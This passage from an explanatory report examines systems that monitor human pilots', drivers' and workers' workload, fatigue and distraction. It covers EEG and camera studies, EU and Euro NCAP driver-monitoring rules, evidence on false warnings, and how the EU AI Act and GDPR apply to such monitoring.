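Even the higher score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a new pilot. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn, but they do not describe keeping each pilot's recordings in the same part. They also seem to have chosen the features using all the recordings, including the test ones. The classifier may also have detected the manoeuvre instead of the mental effort, since a taxiing aircraft shakes differently from one in a steep turn, and the pilot tenses different muscles.

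The data cleaning would be harder to reproduce in live use than the classification. Taheri Gorji and colleagues inspected the signals by eye, removed bad channels partly by hand, and used offline software to remove blinks and muscle activity. On average they kept 19.2 of the 20 channels, and the software filled in the others from neighbouring channels. They also lost some data. They warn that a warm cabin makes pilots sweat, which can spoil the EEG. They also warn that wind and turbulence change how hard a manoeuvre is, but they gave a steep turn the same label in rough air as in calm air.

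Later studies have used lighter equipment. For *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (2025), Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues recorded 22 pilots with six dry electrodes. In *Research on the evaluation model of pilots’ in-flight stress state*, 32 air force pilots wore a small chest device that recorded their heartbeat, breathing and body movement. The device stored the data until after landing, so nothing on board could have responded to it. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* (May 2026) notes that most EEG research on pilots' workload still takes place in simulators.

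*The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a January 2026 review, identifies no hardware or software that fully meets the requirements for airline cockpits. Electronic noise, speech and movement all disturb EEG. Airline pilots don't wear helmets, so EEG or fNIRS would require a tight cap or headband for the whole flight. Both methods would probably also need frequent recalibration, because brain activity shifts over days and weeks.

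### A camera above the workbench

A factory can avoid the cap by filming the workspace. In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload*, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had ten people assemble a gearbox at three levels of difficulty while a robot arm fetched and handed over parts. A camera that measures distance as well as colour tracked each person's head, upper body and hands. The software used this tracking, mainly the direction of the head, to classify whether the person was attending to the assembly, the parts store, the instructions or the robot. It used the upper body when it could not track the head, and it ignored changes too brief to be a real shift of attention. It classified an exchange with the robot as hesitation if the person's hands barely moved.

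People rated the harder versions as more demanding, and the camera's overall score was significantly related to features of the heartbeat in seven of the nine people with complete data. Heartbeat is a weak check on the score, because a harder assembly can also involve more arm movement, which itself raises heart rate. Motionless hands may only mean that the person is waiting for the robot. Xiong and colleagues call their score a behavioural proxy for workload, not a direct measure. A proxy may be enough for some purposes. For example, if the camera shows that a worker spends much of the time searching for parts, the factory can rearrange the parts store without knowing how loaded the worker feels.

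Tracking head direction also fails to detect a person who looks down without turning their head. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, calls this a "lizard" movement in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Its tests cover both this and the "owl" movement, in which the head turns.

### What cars must detect

The first fatigue monitoring systems in cars tracked driving behaviour rather than monitoring the driver directly. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo's Driver Alert used a forward-facing camera to check the car's position in its lane. Many later systems looked for steering movements typical of fatigue, and often also used journey time and time of day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the tests for the drowsiness warnings that EU law now requires. According to the accompanying text,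 the system has to recognise driving or steering patterns that point to fatigue. It must warn the driver by level 8 of the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness.

Since 7 July 2026, all new passenger cars and vans in the EU must also have a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the system must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. Difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance can add 1.5 seconds. Briefly glancing up and back down does not reset the timer. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h.

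"Down" means roughly more than 30 degrees below eye level. The rule excludes the windscreen and windows, a margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side, unless the manufacturer chooses to include part of these areas. The system therefore does not have to warn a driver who stares out of the side window for ten seconds.

The approval tests are easier than real driving conditions. They require only one test driver, who wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, unless the manufacturer allows it. The test set-up must also minimise sunlight. The system must work by day and night and keep false warnings to a minimum, but the clause on false warnings sets no numerical limit. In March 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted a similar regulation based on the EU one (WP.29, *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation*,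 2026).

Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but they ask for more. Driver monitoring can earn 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement.

| State | Sign | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds | Warn, and make collision and lane support more sensitive |
| Short distractions | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 | The same |
| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the sleepiness scale | The same |
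| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | Warn more urgently, then increase sensitivity or steer and control speed |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | The same |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back within 3 seconds of a warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds | Slow the car and bring it to a safe stop or below 10 km/h |

More sensitive collision support warns the driver or brakes at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which at 50 km/h gains nearly three metres. It should be ready after the driver has looked away for at most one second. The adjustment is silent, so a mistake has little effect on the driver. When a driver takes a long look at a mirror, Euro NCAP awards points for this adjustment but not for a warning, because a warning would often be wrong. For the same reason, mild, reversible aid is preferable when the evidence of overload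 is weak.

Euro NCAP also sets conditions that the approval tests leave out. The system has to work from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in daylight, for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and through a face mask or clear glasses. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the steering wheel may stop it from working, but it must then tell the driver within ten seconds. Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer's file, which the test laboratory spot-checks. Euro NCAP drives each car on the road and, under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), can withhold points if drivers would find a feature seriously unacceptable.

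### False warnings on the road

There is little independent evidence about how accurate driver monitoring is. In 2022 the American motoring organisation AAA drove four popular car models on a 24-mile toll-road loop. Its report, *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), recommends that cars with assisted steering and speed control watch the driver directly and switch the assistance off after repeated alerts.

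*Driver monitoring systems 2025*, a road test by the British magazine What Car?, checked for both false warnings and missed distractions. The driver first kept their eyes on the road and noted any false warnings, then drove the route again while looking at the screen, out of the side window and into their lap for up to five seconds. The best system, in a Mazda CX-80, gave no false distraction warnings on the first drive, but the route was only ten miles long. If false warnings occur at random, a system that averages three over that distance still has about a 5% chance of giving none. What Car?'s *Your attention please* adds that the systems must switch themselves back on every time the car starts, which makes the bad ones more aggravating.

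Drivers who have used such a system are more positive. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners in the United States, and 87% said they had the camera system on for most or all drives. Among drivers who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert. They judged some alerts to be false. The survey relies on what drivers noticed and remembered, so it cannot give a true error rate, and a drowsy driver would have trouble noticing a missed warning. According to the full report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drivers can set off false alerts by looking elsewhere for good driving reasons. Too many false alerts annoy drivers, and drivers tend to use other driver aids less when they find them annoying.

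### How far this is from workload

These systems can be simple because the state they look for is visible. A closed eyelid is almost a direct measure of what the car needs to detect, and a gaze directed at the driver's lap is only slightly less direct. Neither measure has to be corrected for the effect of light on pupil size. Workload has no such visible sign. A driver rehearsing an argument may look straight ahead the whole time. The EU rule allows manufacturers to use extra inputs to detect this kind of distraction but does not require them to.

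A similar camera in the ground station could detect that the supervisor of the four aircraft had fallen asleep or turned away from the screens, but not that they were overloaded, because an overloaded supervisor may look very attentive. Using more of the face does not solve this problem yet, since Sale and colleagues' webcam classifier did poorly on new people.

### Emotion, fatigue and the EU AI Act

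The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists emotions such as anger, sadness, excitement and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue; for example, it does not cover systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines repeat that fatigue is not an emotion. A camera that detects a drowsy controller therefore does not fall under the ban.

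Mental workload is on neither list, so its status depends on what the system claims to infer. An estimate of how many more tasks a person can take on is not obviously an inference about emotion, but an output such as "stressed" or "frustrated" is much closer to one. Training labels could make this distinction less clear. The NASA-TLX includes a frustration rating, so a classifier trained on its total score partly learns to infer an emotion, even if its designers call the output workload.

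The safety exception would cover some of these cases, but under the guidelines it applies only to protecting life and health, not property or productivity. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. An employer could invoke the exception to relieve an air traffic controller based on a stress estimate, but not to rank call-centre staff using the same estimate. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, which excludes much of the work on drones and fighter cockpits.

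The EU AI Act classes emotion-inference systems that it does not ban as high-risk, along with many systems that monitor employees' performance. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. For AI that serves as a safety component in aircraft or cars, the Act leaves most requirements to those industries' own rules.

### Health and biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data, or biometric data used to identify a person, unless an exception applies. An eye camera that recognises the operator clearly collects such biometric data. One that only measures pupil size may not, although its data are still personal if they can be linked to the operator. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data identify anyone, so a pupil recording can count as biometric under that Act but not under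 the GDPR.

Heart recordings are more likely to count as health data. An ECG taken to estimate workload can also show an irregular heartbeat, and a record of poor sleep or repeated exhaustion may point to an illness. Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data. However, the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, considers employees unlikely to consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Employers can instead rely on certain duties under employment law, or on occupational medicine, where a professional bound by secrecy must handle the data.

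The distraction rule for cars avoids much of this by design. The system may not use biometric data to identify the driver, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work. Even so, The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) calls the camera the most contentious part of the new vehicle rules.

### Machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning in March 2024 as a non-binding concept paper. The paper classifies systems that assist people as Level 1 and systems that work with people as a team as Level 2. A display that showed two pilots each other's workload would probably be Level 1. A system that took over tasks according to the pilots' workload would be closer to Level 2 and would face stricter requirements.

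Developers have to define the conditions in which the system should work, show that their data represent those conditions, and test on data kept apart from the training data. A random split of recordings from ten students on good-weather training flights would be weak evidence for the last two requirements. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval, but workload estimates often need to adjust to each pilot and each day. Recalculating a pilot's baseline by a fixed procedure might be acceptable, but retraining the classifier during flights would fall outside the paper's scope. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

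### What operators stand to lose

Monitoring data from an operator who agrees to be monitored may later be used against them. Suppose the supervisor of the four aircraft misses a fault, and the log shows "probably drowsy" two minutes earlier. An employer could treat this as proof of negligence, although the estimate may be wrong and the employer may have set the shift pattern that caused the fatigue. Pilots have more at stake because they need a valid medical certificate to fly, and a heart sensor worn for a workload aid could reveal a condition that ends their career. The signals are also affected by life outside work, such as poor sleep or drinking the previous evening. Euro NCAP already awards points to cars that detect impairment from alcohol or drugs.

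Airlines have dealt with a similar problem in handling recorded flight data. EU rules require operators of large aircraft to analyse these data for safety, under a programme that must be non-punitive and protect the people the data come from. Airlines and pilots' representatives sign an agreement on who can see the data and when anyone may identify a crew. The same terms could apply to workload estimates, so that the employer would see only totals across many shifts and would need other evidence to discipline anyone.

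Keeping the data on the console and deleting it after the shift would protect operators further, but it conflicts with the need for records and, for some systems, with accuracy. Investigators may want the estimates after an accident, and the AI Act requires employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A car can start without stored data on every journey, because Euro NCAP allows it one minute of driving to start measuring the driver and up to ten minutes at speed to learn to detect impairment. Sale and colleagues' personal workload classifiers, however, needed longer, labelled recordings, which few control rooms could repeat at the start of each shift. A system that relies on such a classifier has to store a profile and know whose it is. The operator could carry the profile on a card, so that the employer never holds it.
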